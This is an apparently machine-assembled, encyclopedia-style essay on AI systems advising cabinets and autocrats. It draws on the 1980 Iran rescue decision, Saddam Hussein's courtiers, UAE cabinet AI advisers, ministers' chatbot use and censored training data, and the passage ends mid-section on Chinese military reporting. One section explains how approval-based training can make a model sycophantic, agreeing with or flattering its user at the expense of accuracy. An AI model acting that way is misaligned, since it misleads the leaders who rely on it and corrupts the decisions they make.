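# AI advisers to autocrats and other strategic decision-makers: effects on the quality and concentration of state decisions

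## How leaders get advice, and what an AI adviser is

An AI adviser is an artificial intelligence system whose output a leader or the leader's staff uses to decide what the state should do. The newest kind uses a large language model ("model" for short), the type of system behind today's chatbots, which is trained on very large amounts of text to produce text. Military writers also use an older and broader term, "decision-support system", for software that sorts information or proposes options while a person formally decides. Strategic decisions matter most here. These are choices about a state's main aims or its use of force, such as whether to go to war, rather than about how to conduct a single operation.

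Leaders rarely see the facts behind such choices for themselves. Diplomats, intelligence services, ministries and general staffs gather and interpret the facts, then draft and debate the options before they reach the leader. An AI adviser joins this process at one or more points, and its effect depends heavily on which ones.

### One decision from first report to final review

Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran on 4 November 1979, and 52 Americans remained captive for 444 days, according to *Part IV*, a United States Institute of Peace guide to the American records. In April 1980 President Jimmy Carter sent a military force to free them. The records of that decision are now largely open, so readers can trace it from start to finish.

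The first stage was collecting intelligence, and it was slow. Planners lacked reliable information on where in Tehran the hostages were. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the later review lists this among the reasons for the delay until spring. At this stage an AI system can act as a summariser, translating, sorting and condensing more reports than any staff could read, but it cannot supply information that nobody reported.

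Analysts then had to work out from the reports what the captors intended, what a shifting Iranian leadership would do, and how many helicopters would break down over the desert. A forecaster is an adviser that answers questions like these by assigning probabilities to events. A useful forecaster is calibrated, meaning that the events it rates at 70 per cent happen about 70 per cent of the time.

At the options stage, staffs draft courses of action, the military term for complete ways of carrying out a mission, and the commander compares them before choosing one. The Department of Defense's *DOD Testimony in Rescue Operation* records officials' account of planning the 1980 hostage rescue mission in Iran. They said the planners studied several alternatives, settled early on helicopters, and kept the force small because a larger one raised the risk of a leak that could have killed the hostages.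 An AI planner drafts such options and may test them in a crisis simulation (or wargame), an exercise in which people or models play states or leaders in an invented crisis. Such a test should show the risk of escalation, a step that raises the intensity or scope of a conflict, such as the war with Iran that was feared in 1980.

Debate was the weakest stage. Commanders went through the plan at the Pentagon on 15 and 16 April, but the officers who later reviewed the mission listed independent review of plans among their eleven major issues and found that secrecy had kept people from doing many things that might have helped. An AI sparring partner could help at this stage by arguing against the favoured plan, looking for its unstated assumptions or playing the enemy. This is attractive when a plan is secret, because each extra human critic might leak it.

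The choice itself took a day. According to the State Department's *After Action Report*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, approved the plan on 16 April, and Carter approved it that evening after the task force commander, his deputy and the commander of the ground force briefed him. An AI adviser has no formal place in this step as long as a person decides, but it may still strongly influence the result through automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

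The software's authority is separate from its role. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, a study of language models in simulated conflicts, Drinkall (2025) distinguishes chatbots that advise human decision-makers, systems that suggest courses of action but cannot execute them, and agents with authority to act on their own. More generally, an AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to carry out a multi-step task without a person directing each step. Drinkall also separates software that helps commanders see the situation from software that proposes what to do about it, since proposals change the set of choices a commander considers. That distinction seems right, though a summary that omits an awkward report can narrow those choices just as much.

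The force set out on 24 April. More helicopters failed than anyone had expected, visibility was poor, and the mission stopped at a landing site in the desert. The New Zealand newspaper Press reported in *‘Bad luck’ foiled rescue attempt* (1980) that eight American servicemen died in the rush to leave. The last stage was review, in which people compare what they expected with what happened. An AI summariser or sparring partner can help with this too, if somebody kept a record of the forecasts.

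### Decision quality is not outcome

Decision quality means how well someone made a decision given what they could have known at the time. It depends on accurate facts, real alternatives, calibrated probabilities and a chance to correct errors. Sound decisions sometimes fail and reckless ones sometimes succeed, so the rescue's failure alone doesn't show that it was a bad decision.

People tend to judge decisions by their outcomes, even when they think they shouldn't. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave 20 students descriptions of medical decisions that included the odds. In one, a physician chose a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but that killed 8 per cent of patients. The students rated the thinking behind the choice from −3 (inexcusable) to +3 (clearly correct). Their average rating was 0.85 when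 they were told that the operation had succeeded and −0.05 when they were told that the man had died, although the physician had known the same things in both versions. The sample was small, but ratings were higher after a success in most of the matched cases, and participants across the whole study who were asked about it thought that they should ignore outcomes.

Baron and Hershey add an exception that matters for the study of governments. When outsiders do not know what the decision-maker knew, a bad result is legitimate but weak evidence of a bad decision. Outsiders studying closed regimes often have no other evidence.

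There is more evidence about the rescue. Six senior officers under Admiral James Holloway, none of whom had taken part in the planning, examined it that summer. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Rescue Mission Report* (1980) sets out their conclusions that the plan was feasible, that it probably had the best chance of success of any available, and that "the decision to execute was justified". They also criticised the plan for having too few spare helicopters, weak provision for bad weather and no full rehearsal, though they acknowledged that some of these faults were clearer in hindsight. Given the figures they had, the planners may well have seen eight helicopters as the best compromise between secrecy and spare capacity.

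The verdict is open to dispute because the Joint Chiefs had approved the mission and then commissioned the review, and every reviewer was a military officer. Stansfield Turner, the director of central intelligence, commented on the findings in the *Letter From Director of Central Intelligence Turner to the Chairman*, and told the White House that he was displeased with the report and wanted an outside commission. Still, Carter most likely made a defensible choice on a plan that too few outsiders had challenged. That lack of challenge would be a reason to want better critics, human or AI, even if the helicopters had worked.

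### The autocrat's information problem

Carter's advisers could disagree with him without fearing for their lives. An autocrat is a ruler whom no free election, court or legislature can reliably remove or overrule. He has a deeper problem than Carter did, because the more his subjects and officials fear him, the less they tell him the truth, and so the less he knows. The standard source on this problem, known as the autocrat's information problem, is the economist Ronald Wintrobe's book *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998). Its second chapter, *The Dictator's Dilemma*, starts from the point that a dictator cannot use force or money to find out whether people worship him sincerely or because he commands it. Wintrobe then argues that the more power a dictator has, the more reason he has to be afraid.

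Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator’s Dilemma?*, turned this into a formal model of a ruler and an opposition. Let *p* be the chance, before anyone has spoken, that the ruler is popular. A popular ruler always sees a show of support. An unpopular one sees it with probability *q*, and *q* rises with repression, because frightened people cheer. After the cheering, the chance that the ruler really is popular is

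*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*).

Suppose *p* is 40 per cent. In a mild regime where *q* is 10 per cent, applause raises the ruler's estimate to 87 per cent. In a harsh one where *q* is 90 per cent, it raises the estimate only to 43 per cent, so he has learned almost nothing. He can then call out his security forces at some cost, perhaps against no threat at all, or do nothing and risk missing a real one. Nicolae Ceauşescu of Romania took the risk of relying on applause. In late 1989 he addressed a crowd that jeered him, and he was dead within four days.

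Wintrobe's conclusion is too strong. Repression also makes it easier to mobilise, so the most repressive rulers in the model mobilise regardless of what the crowd does, and they survive. (That repression destroys information is an assumption of the model, not a result, though few scholars of autocracy would dispute it.) A badly informed ruler can therefore be quite safe at home, but he may still make terrible decisions for the state, above all in war, where the enemy has no reason to cooperate.

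Saddam Hussein's Iraq is the best-documented case, because American researchers obtained the regime's papers and recordings after the 2003 invasion and interviewed its generals and ministers. The Joint Center for Operational Analysis' *Iraqi Perspectives Project* (2006) reports their findings. In 1982, at a low point in the war with Iran, Saddam asked his ministers for candid advice. The health minister suggested that he step down until peace came. Saddam had the minister killed, and the others then unanimously insisted that Saddam stay. At a military conference in December 1995, a general named Hamdani argued that the army could not match American forces and should retrain for guerrilla war. Saddam was furious, and the officers due to speak next changed their reports. The air force had prepared a study concluding that the force would be finished by the end of 1996, but rewrote it to promise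 growing strength. In 2000, mechanics took money to repair some seventy army vehicles and returned them cleaned and freshly painted, but none would start. Saddam's son Qusay had already told his father that the vehicles worked, and ordered that nobody correct the error.

Some of this testimony comes from defeated men with good reason to blame Saddam, but the captured documents and tapes support it. In remarks published by the Washington Institute, an American think tank, Amatzia Baram concluded from this material that Saddam's advisers believed the key to survival was never to give him bad news.

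Fear was only part of the problem, because Saddam also rejected some accurate warnings that did reach him. When his army chief of staff told him in 1990 that Iraq would lose a war with the United States, Saddam dismissed him. He also forbade his intelligence services to interpret American politics, saying that analysis was his own speciality. A frank adviser would have told Saddam more of the truth but would not have made him more willing to hear it.

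Elected leaders also attract flatterers and can brush warnings aside. *President Bush and the Invasion of Iraq* (Pfiffner, 2018) recounts how George W. Bush took the United States to war in 2003 despite the reservations of former generals and of officials who had served his father. Democracies differ from autocracies in how severe this problem is and in how mistakes get corrected. In a democracy, critics can publish, legislators can demand papers and voters can remove the leader. Congress had a version of the Holloway findings within about three months of the failed rescue, and the public had it a month later. By contrast, when Saddam ordered studies of the lessons of the 1991 Gulf War, his officers began from the premise that invading Kuwait had been militarily sound. Democratic correction usually comes after the decision, however, and in 2003 it came too late to prevent the invasion.

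### How developers train a language model

Whether an AI adviser would ease or worsen these problems depends partly on how developers build it. They begin with an enormous collection of text, including web pages, books and computer code, and cut it into tokens, each about a word or part of a word. The model predicts each next token. After each batch of predictions, an automatic procedure slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, of which a large model has many billions, to make the right token more probable. To predict such varied text well, the model has to learn grammar, facts and common patterns of argument. Because it learns from what people wrote, it learns nothing about an event that nobody dared to write about, and a claim repeated on a thousand sites tends to influence it more than a claim made once, whether or not the claim is true.

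At this point the model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers therefore train it on examples of good answers, then ask people to pick the better of two answers to the same question. They use many of these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a person would prefer, and they adjust the main model until its answers score well on the reward model. Training on human preferences in this way is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Many developers now also use ratings from other AI systems and train the model on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check.

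Human ratings measure approval, which tracks accuracy less reliably when raters can't tell whether an answer is correct. Raters may then prefer a fluent, agreeable answer to a correct but unwelcome one. This is one source of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. Strategic advice is difficult to rate for accuracy because, as Drinkall notes, strategic questions seldom have a single right answer to compare with the model's. Forecasts are an exception because they can eventually be checked against events.

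Once a model is in use, a leader's staff steer it mainly through its standing instructions, the documents they give it and how they word their questions. A government that controls its own model can also choose the text it is trained on and the people who rate its answers during training.

This evidence supports two opposed expectations of an AI adviser. The hopeful one is that it would speak candidly because it has no career to protect and no family for the secret police to threaten. It could have told Saddam in 1995 what Hamdani told him, and kept repeating it. The other is that it would repeat the ruler's own assumptions and make them seem objective. It would be working from the air force's rewritten study, on questions drafted by aides who knew which answer he wanted, after training that rewarded approval. A ruler who has learned to discount courtiers' praise may see no reason to discount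 a computer's.

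## Where AI already advises cabinets and officials

Governments now get AI advice from sources ranging from a system formally attached to a cabinet to a chatbot on a minister's own account. Nearly all the official statements about the formal systems come from the governments that run them. Private use leaves few traces, so outsiders have to rely on interviews and a handful of released documents.

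### The United Arab Emirates' Cabinet

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has given AI an unusually formal role in government. The country is a federation of seven hereditary monarchies, and voters cannot remove its president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, or its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, who also rules Dubai. In June 2025 the prime minister announced that a "National Artificial Intelligence System" would become an advisory member of the Cabinet in January 2026. According to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed announces AI system to become advisory UAE Cabinet member*, it would also join the Ministerial Development Council and the boards of all federal bodies and government companies. It would analyse these bodies' decisions immediately and give technical advice.

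A much larger plan followed in April 2026. The government intends to move half of its sectors, services and operations to AI agents within two years, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. Most of this concerns public services and office procedures, but during those two years the government will assess ministers and directors general partly on how fast they adopt the new methods. That gives them good reason to praise the technology and little reason to report its mistakes, which is a small-scale version of the autocrat's information problem.

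Later that month the prime minister renamed the Ministerial Development Council the Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development. Its tasks include reviewing policies, laws and strategies before they go to the Cabinet and supervising the spread of AI through the federal government, according to the state news agency's report *Mohammed bin Rashid renames Ministerial Development Council* (WAM, 2026). The council therefore both promotes the technology and vets the proposals that officials prepare using AI.

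The UAE announced its Cabinet AI Advisor, a system of 32 specialised AI advisers, on 2 September 2026. Khaleej Times' *UAE launches 32 AI Cabinet advisers to support government decision-making* (2026) treats the announcement as a launch, not a plan. According to the official description in Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*, the advisers estimate the financial, economic, social and environmental effects of programmes, policies and laws that come before the Cabinet, compare them with practice abroad and with national priorities, and make recommendations. The system also links each new topic to past Cabinet decisions and presents a final recommendation, according to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026). After ministers decide, it tracks how departments carry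 out the decision.

That statement does not mention the National Artificial Intelligence System. The first system may have received its seat in January as promised, or the second may be the same project under a new name, eight months late.

Such a system could well improve decisions. A ministry tends to study effects within its own field, and no minister remembers every earlier decision that a new law might contradict. In WAM's *Emirati experts* (2026), the AI strategist Yaser Alshehhi gives the example of a transport policy that affects the economy, infrastructure and society. Software that finds those links early can help ministers correct errors while they are still easy to fix. Alshehhi and his colleagues belong to a government training programme and spoke to a state agency, so their approval is weak evidence. It is more interesting that one of them, Sultan AlRaeesi, was calling for clear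 rules on transparency, validation and accountability nine days after the launch.

The recommendations draw on "an approved set of inputs and sources". This limit is useful because it shuts out unreliable web pages and makes it harder for an outsider to plant false text, but it also gives considerable power to whoever approves the list. If officials leave out an audit of a failed project, none of the 32 advisers will have it, and ministers may mistake the advisers' agreement for independent confirmation. The government has not described any of the 32 as having the job of arguing against proposals.

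On the same day, the Cabinet approved a system for issuing its decisions with support from AI agents and the Cabinet AI Advisor. The stated purpose is speed and continuity of work. The official wording could mean either that software prepares and circulates the text of decisions ministers have already made, or that ministers approve items between meetings based on an AI recommendation, without ever discussing them together. The second arrangement would remove the debate stage from an unknown share of Cabinet business.

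In its launch statement, the government did not name the models behind the system, publish an error rate or describe any outside audit. It also did not explain what happens when a minister rejects a recommendation or when two of the advisers disagree. Seventeen partners had joined the government's wider AI ecosystem by late November, according to The National's *Sheikh Hamdan oversees expansion of government AI ecosystem as 17 partners join* (2026), but membership does not show which models answer ministers' questions. Without an error rate or a record of rejected advice, outsiders can't judge whether the system improves decisions, and it isn't clear that ministers can either.

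The system's stated work is mainly domestic policy, and none of these announcements gives it a part in decisions on war or diplomacy. The closest they come to strategy is an October meeting at which the ministerial council discussed a proposed law on the country's reserves of essential commodities. The council also heard about AI projects under development in "strategic government work", a phrase that WAM's *Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development reviews progress on FedAI* (2026) does not explain. The intended use is probably broader than the present one. WAM's *Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development reviews Second Phase* (2026) reports that the council's chairman, Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, said in September that AI agents should help "to shape policies and decisions". By then, the first phase of the wider agent project had consisted of training,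 surveying services and setting priorities.

At the government's annual meetings in November, Mohammad Al Gergawi, the minister of Cabinet affairs, told 500 senior officials that one of their aims was to make decisions faster, according to *محمد القرقاوي* in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. The ministerial council met during the same event to review progress on AI, with an agenda that covered the labour market, energy, taxation and medicines. The meetings were an obvious occasion to report results, but the official account, WAM's *Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence & Development reviews national programmes* (2026), gives no figures on what AI had achieved.

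Two weeks later, on 25 November, the Cabinet approved a strategy that aims to train 80,000 federal employees, at least halve the time needed for government operations and for developing strategies, and improve the quality and accuracy of government output by 90 per cent. WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026) gives no baseline for the quality and accuracy target. If four out of five documents are accurate today, accuracy cannot rise by 90 per cent, since it would pass 100. The target might mean 90 per cent fewer errors, which would cut the faulty share from 20 per cent to 2, but measuring that would require a count of current errors. Speed is far easier to measure, so a government that rewards measurable results will probably make decisions faster even if their quality does not improve.

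Albania's "AI minister", Diella, handles public procurement. The job affects how public money is spent, but despite the title, it has little in common with advising a cabinet on policy.

### Tools for officials

Far more advice probably reaches governments through ordinary office software. One example is Redbox, a chatbot for British civil servants that could research a subject, summarise documents and present the result as a Cabinet note. In the summer of 2025 it had over 6,000 users, who sent 30,000 messages a week. By October the government was closing it down, partly because many departments could now use Microsoft's Copilot for free. These details come from *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?*, a study by the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch.

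Redbox's users sent only about five messages a week each on average. But a Cabinet note determines which facts and options ministers see, so a junior official who asks Redbox for a summary may shape a decision several levels up. The minister who reads the note may never learn that a model wrote the first draft.

The American counterpart is GenAI.mil, a website the Pentagon opened in December 2025 to give its military and civilian staff access to commercial chatbots, beginning with Google's Gemini. It is a general tool for drafting, research and summaries, separate from the specialised software that staffs use to plan operations. Staff can use it to edit a travel request or to summarise reports for a paper on Taiwan, so counts of users or messages are a poor measure of its effect on strategy.

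Foreign ministries have used AI for routine tasks such as speech-writing, and some are now testing it on harder problems. WBHM's *Is AI the future of America's foreign policy?* describes experiments at the State Department and British work on planning negotiations with AI. Outside government, the Futures Lab at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, runs AI projects on diplomacy with Pentagon funding. For a program called Strategic Headwinds, its researchers trained a model on hundreds of peace treaties and on news articles about the negotiating positions of Russia and Ukraine. The model looks for points on which the two sides might agree.

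The lab's director, Benjamin Jensen, thinks the practical use of such tools is still in its infancy. For example, when his team asked one system about deterrence in the Arctic, it took "deterrence" to mean police work and speculated about arresting Indigenous people for throwing snowballs. Jensen proposes more training on treaties and diplomatic cables, which would probably fix that mistake. The mistake was easy to catch, but a model that was slightly wrong about what Moscow regards as a threat would produce a paper that looked sensible.

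In May 2026 the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti carried a report on AI in strategic policy, which argues that AI should make analysis faster and more disciplined without replacing the state's judgement. It recommends using AI to sort data, detect weak signals, build scenarios and test assumptions. It says AI cannot yet make decisions about escalation, the use of force or irreversible steps.

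The Russian applications in the report are mostly civilian. One model compares the activities and indicators of national projects with the country's goals. Others estimate when river ice will break up before the spring floods, or help establish the causes of forest fires from satellite images. Officials soon find out whether an ice forecast was right, but they may never find out whether a judgement about how an enemy would respond to a threat was correct.

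The report lists five limits on AI advice: poor data, models whose reasoning nobody can fully inspect, users who stop looking for contrary evidence, deliberate attacks on the system, and dependence on foreign technology. It warns that peacetime data cannot replace data from a real crisis or war. Its main safeguard is a named official who has the right to reject the machine's recommendation and a separate, non-machine way to check it. This safeguard is more specific than anything in the UAE's launch statement.

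None of the five limits concerns subordinates who falsify reports out of fear. The report attributes bad conclusions to scarce data, outdated information systems and a shortage of trained staff. The Iraqi air force's rewritten 1995 study might well have met those standards, since it was recent, available and produced by professionals. The report is also a proposal for good practice, so it doesn't show what the Kremlin uses.

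### Leaders' own chatbots

Some leaders consult chatbots directly, without going through staff. Ulf Kristersson, as Swedish prime minister, told the business newspaper Dagens industri in August 2025 that he quite often used AI services for a second opinion, asking what others had done and whether he should think the complete opposite. His spokesman said that he did not put security-sensitive information into them. By his account, Kristersson used chatbots to challenge his thinking, which is arguably how a leader can gain most from them, provided that the leader takes the objections seriously.

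Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, has described his habits in more detail, telling Die Zeit that he often spends one or two hours a day with chatbots, particularly Anthropic's Claude. He dictates unsorted ideas, asks the model to structure them and add two or three more, thinks about the answer and tries again, usually four or five times. When AlgorithmWatch asked his ministry for the prompts, it replied that he had not used chatbots in his capacity as minister. Both statements may be sincere if he used a private account, but he would still use the ideas he developed there in his work as minister.

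The best documentary evidence comes from Britain, and it is slight. After a freedom-of-information request from the magazine New Scientist, the government released seven questions that Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, had asked ChatGPT. He asked it to define digital inclusion, suggest podcasts for him to appear on, and explain why small and medium-sized businesses in Britain were so slow to adopt AI. The last is a policy question within his own field, and the answer could have influenced which explanation he found most plausible, but the released prompts do not show that it did. It is also unclear whether the prompts are typical of ministers, because the government rejected later requests for broader lists as "vexatious".

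These cases all come from democracies, where journalists can ask for records and politicians sometimes volunteer the information. They reflect where officials disclose their use of AI more than where they use it, because an autocrat who regularly consults a chatbot has no reason to mention it.

### The American tariffs of April 2025

Many people believe that a chatbot has already set a major national policy. In April 2025 the Trump administration announced a separate tariff rate for each of a long list of countries. The office of the United States Trade Representative published the method. Let *m* be American imports from a country and *x* American exports to it. The starting rate was

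(*m* − *x*) / (*ε* × *φ* × *m*),

where *ε* measures how strongly import demand responds to prices and *φ* is the share of a tariff that feeds through into import prices. The office set *ε* at 4 and *φ* at 0.25. Their product is 1, so they cancel out and leave the trade deficit divided by imports. The administration then halved the result and applied a minimum of 10 per cent. A poor country that sells the United States $5 billion of clothing and buys $1 billion of goods gets a starting rate of 80 per cent and a tariff of 40 per cent, whatever tariffs it charges itself.

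Observers had already worked out this ratio from the published rates. They then found that several chatbots gave much the same formula when asked how to solve trade deficits, along with warnings that it was crude and risky. AlgorithmWatch suggests that the administration took the chatbots' answer and ignored the warnings, though it calls the example "admittedly unprovable".

The concession should carry more weight than the suggestion. The resemblance is evidence of chatbot use only to the extent that officials with a chatbot were more likely to reach this formula than officials without one. Anyone who wants a single number per country out of trade balances will soon think of dividing the deficit by imports. If using a chatbot doubled the chance of arriving at the formula, the match would raise an initial estimate of 10 per cent for the probability of chatbot use to about 18 per cent. These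 numbers are illustrative, and someone who thinks no trade official would invent such a formula unaided will get a higher figure. But the observers also knew what answer they were looking for when they wrote their questions, which makes a match less surprising.

Even proof that an official had used a chatbot would not establish that it influenced the decision to impose high tariffs. The president had wanted them for decades. A chatbot might have supplied the arithmetic for a decision he had already made, in which case it changed the rates for particular countries but not the policy. Drafts and chatbot logs from the weeks before the announcement could resolve this, but none are public.

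### Announced, in use, or decisive

It helps to distinguish between systems that a government has announced, systems that people use, and systems that have demonstrably changed a decision.

| Case | Best public evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| UAE National AI System as Cabinet member | Announcement with a start date | Announced |
| UAE Cabinet AI Advisor | Official statement and press reports of launch | In use, on the government's word |
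| UAE system for issuing Cabinet decisions | Cabinet approval | Announced |
| Redbox | User and message counts | In use until its closure |
| GenAI.mil | Open to staff since December 2025 | In use; effect on strategy unknown |
| Strategic Headwinds | Public research program | In use by researchers |
| Kristersson and Wildberger | Their own statements | In use |
| Kyle | Released prompts | In use |
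| American tariff formula | Resemblance to chatbot answers | Use unproven |

No case reaches the third grade, which requires knowing what the decision-maker intended before the advice, what the AI adviser recommended, and what changed afterwards. The UAE could produce such a record quite easily by keeping ministers' initial positions alongside the system's recommendations, and this record would be more informative than any of the November targets.

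With 30,000 messages a week going through Redbox alone, chatbots have very likely altered the wording and emphasis of many official papers, and this has probably changed some minor decisions. Leaders and their staffs also have access to these tools, and some use them to think about policy, but no public evidence yet shows that an AI adviser changed a strategic decision about war or a state's main aims.

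## How fear and censorship distort what the AI is told

In an autocracy, frightened people write much of the text that an AI adviser learns from and many of the reports that officials give it. Scholars disagree about whether software can overcome the resulting distortion.

In 2018 the historian Yuval Noah Harari argued that dictators' urge to gather all information and power in one place, a handicap in the twentieth century, could become an advantage in the twenty-first, because machine learning would let them make sense of what they gathered.

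### From silence to bad policy

In *Spirals of Delusion*, the political scientists Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) argue nearly the reverse. They treat every government as a feedback system that adopts a policy, learns how it worked and adjusts. A dictator has closed most of the channels through which a democracy learns of its mistakes, and relies instead on informers, petitions and secret opinion research. Machine learning appears to offer him a substitute for those channels, since he could learn what his subjects want from their data without letting them say it in public.

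They argue that this fails because of a feedback loop. A ruler punishes people who criticise a policy, so they stop criticising it, and local officials, whose promotions depend on good figures, report that all is well. The data therefore contain little criticism, and a system that learns from them finds little opposition and reports what looks like consent. The ruler, who sees the software as a calm expert rather than another courtier, extends the policy and cracks down on the remaining critics. More people then go quiet, which makes the next batch of data worse.

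Software can also create a feedback loop. A system that learns from arrest records where to send the police sends them to districts with many arrests, where they make more arrests, which seem to confirm the prediction. Under a dictator, a system that learns from arrests to identify dissidents likewise reproduces the suspicions the police already had. Residents of a democracy can protest or talk to a newspaper, but people who complain under a dictator risk having their complaints treated as further evidence against them.

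A clear example involves very little AI. China built an online system for reporting infectious diseases after the SARS epidemic of 2003. When a similar illness appeared in Wuhan in late 2019, city officials did not use it. They punished a doctor who raised the alarm and kept saying there were no new cases until an important local political meeting was over. Better software in Beijing would have made no difference, because nobody had entered the cases.

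Autocrats know they lack honest information, however, and some weaken this circle by deliberately leaving channels open. Farrell and colleagues cite 2013 research suggesting that Chinese censors were slow to delete complaints because the leadership learned something useful from them. But Farrell and colleagues doubt that this tolerance can last under Xi Jinping. Xi has also recognised that some of his own government's statistics were misleading. Officials had moved villagers into crowded city flats to improve the poverty figures, and he came to doubt that uniform numerical targets were a good guide to progress.

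The spiral can also occur without software, as it does in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, a formal model of autocracy. In the model, repression raises what the ruler stands to lose if he falls, so he promotes loyal people over competent ones and makes more mistakes. The claim specific to AI is therefore only that software speeds up the spiral and makes its results look objective. A police chief who opens an empty complaints file may wonder why it is empty, but a program that summarises ten thousand files probably won't flag the empty ones unless someone has told it to look for gaps.

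In *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*, Farrell (2023) later called the article's bold statements "plausibility claims". He pointed readers to Eddie Yang, a doctoral student who had independently reached a similar argument and tested it.

### Yang's test on Chinese posts

Yang extended the autocrat's information problem to software and called it the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma". In his model, as repression leads more citizens to hide their views, the training data contain less useful information and the AI performs worse.

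As Farrell describes the test, Yang started with 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese microblogging service. He scored them with a real political-sensitivity model from a Chinese social media company he did not name. This closely approximated the tools that Chinese censors use. According to the abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?*, the AI became less accurate at censorship as existing censorship and repression increased. Accuracy fell further in times of crisis, when people reveal what they had been hiding; a system trained on years of cautious posts has few examples of what angry people write.

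Adding more Weibo posts barely improved accuracy, but adding posts by Chinese-language users of Twitter, which Beijing's censors don't control, improved it significantly. A 2025 conference version, Yang's *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, renames the dilemma the "authoritarian data problem" and reports the same findings.

Yang measured how well software finds politically sensitive posts, which is a different task from advising a cabinet. The newest language models are also trained on far more foreign text than a Weibo classifier, so they may recognise unfamiliar complaints or coded jokes more easily, which would make them better at censorship. But this would be less useful to a ruler who wants to know how many people hold a view, because people who keep quiet write no posts for a model to detect.

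### Why a larger sample does not help

Suppose that 30 per cent of the population oppose a policy, that 80 per cent of these opponents hide it, and that no supporter pretends to be an opponent. Let *p* be the true share of opponents and *h* the share of them who hide. The share that the ruler's system can measure is

*m* = *p*(1 − *h*) = 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06.

The system's estimate of opposition is 6 per cent, when the true figure is 30 per cent. With a random sample of 1,000 people, the usual 95 per cent margin of error is about 1.5 points either way, and with a million people it shrinks to about 0.05 points. A ruler who pays for the larger sample becomes more confident, believing that opposition lies between 5.95 and 6.05 per cent, but the estimate is still 24 points too low.

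He could correct the figure by dividing it by 1 − *h*, but he would need to know *h*, and the answer is very sensitive to it.

| Share of opponents who hide | True opposition when the system measures 6% |
|---|---|
| None | 6% |
| 50% | 12% |
| 80% | 30% |
| 90% | 60% |

The same measurement could therefore reflect either a fringe or a majority. *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018), a statistical paper that uses Chinese censorship as an example, argues that analysts can correct for distorted text if they know the rates of distortion. However, a frightened population conceals those rates. In *How We Express Ourselves Freely* (2022), a survey of Chinese social media users, 90.4 per cent of 523 respondents admitted to some self-censorship. That figure cannot be used as *h* because it counts people who once softened a comment the same as people who never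 post an honest opinion.

Concealment also changes over time. If a crackdown raises true opposition from 30 to 40 per cent, and the share of opponents who hide their views from 80 to 90 per cent, measured opposition falls from 6 to 4 per cent, and it looks to the ruler as if the crackdown is winning people over.

A ruler could estimate *h* by comparing what people say publicly with what they say in secret, for instance in an anonymous poll. Researchers also use list questions, which ask people how many statements on a list they agree with but not which ones, so that their answers don't reveal their view of any one statement. These methods work only when respondents believe their answers are safe, and a government known for surveillance will struggle to convince them of that.

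Officials can also make opposition look larger than it is. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) points out that local officials may bury incidents when the leadership demands stability and inflate threats when it demands vigilance, as Soviet intelligence officers abroad did when Moscow wanted signs of a coming nuclear attack. If officials record a share *f* of non-opponents as opponents, the measurement becomes *p*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *p*)*f*. The ruler then has to estimate two unknown rates, *h* and *f*, and may not know whether his figure is too low or too high.

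### Where to set the alarm

Anastasopoulos and Lian are mainly concerned with repression. Any system that scores people for risk needs a threshold above which it raises an alarm. Lowering the threshold means missing fewer real opponents but catching and angering more innocent people. In their example, a system that is 99 per cent accurate scans a million people, ten of whom are genuine threats. It will probably find nearly all ten but also flag about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one alarm in a thousand is correct.

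Their conclusion that no improvement in AI can remove this problem is too strong, because the result depends on the assumed error rate. A system with one false alarm per million people would make a single mistake in this example. But reaching that rate would take many confirmed examples of people who are rare and trying to hide, and Yang's findings suggest that such examples are scarcest where repression is heaviest.

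An AI adviser that warns of unrest or attack needs a threshold for when to warn. If it warns too readily, the leader learns to ignore it. In an autocracy, the person who sets the threshold may care less about accuracy than about which kind of mistake the ruler punishes.

Officials can also distort data by raising false alarms. During a banking scandal in the Chinese province of Henan in 2022, local officials reportedly turned depositors' health codes red, the colour for quarantine, to keep them from travelling to a protest. Anyone in Beijing who used those codes to follow the epidemic would have counted these depositors as health risks.

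### The Chinese army's reports

China's armed forces are the most important current case, because Xi Jinping is removing senior officers while the forces invest heavily in AI, including planning software. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, two of the country's most senior generals. That left the seven-seat Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, with two members, Xi and an officer who had spent his career in discipline inspection.

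Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, looked for signs that the army sees a connection between the purges and its AI. Lim collected more than 145,000 articles published between January 2018 and June 2026 in the People's Liberation Army Daily, the commission's official newspaper. About 57,000 of them dealt with AI, command or party control. Lim then searched the full text for combinations of Chinese keywords, so the results show how often certain phrases and themes occur and are not based on a close reading of each article.

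Articles stating that a human commander keeps final authority over AI rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Over the same years, articles mentioning AI rose from 967 to 2,513, and those linking AI with command roughly tripled. Because the statements about human authority did not grow much faster than coverage of the subject, their increase is weak evidence of growing anxiety about AI.

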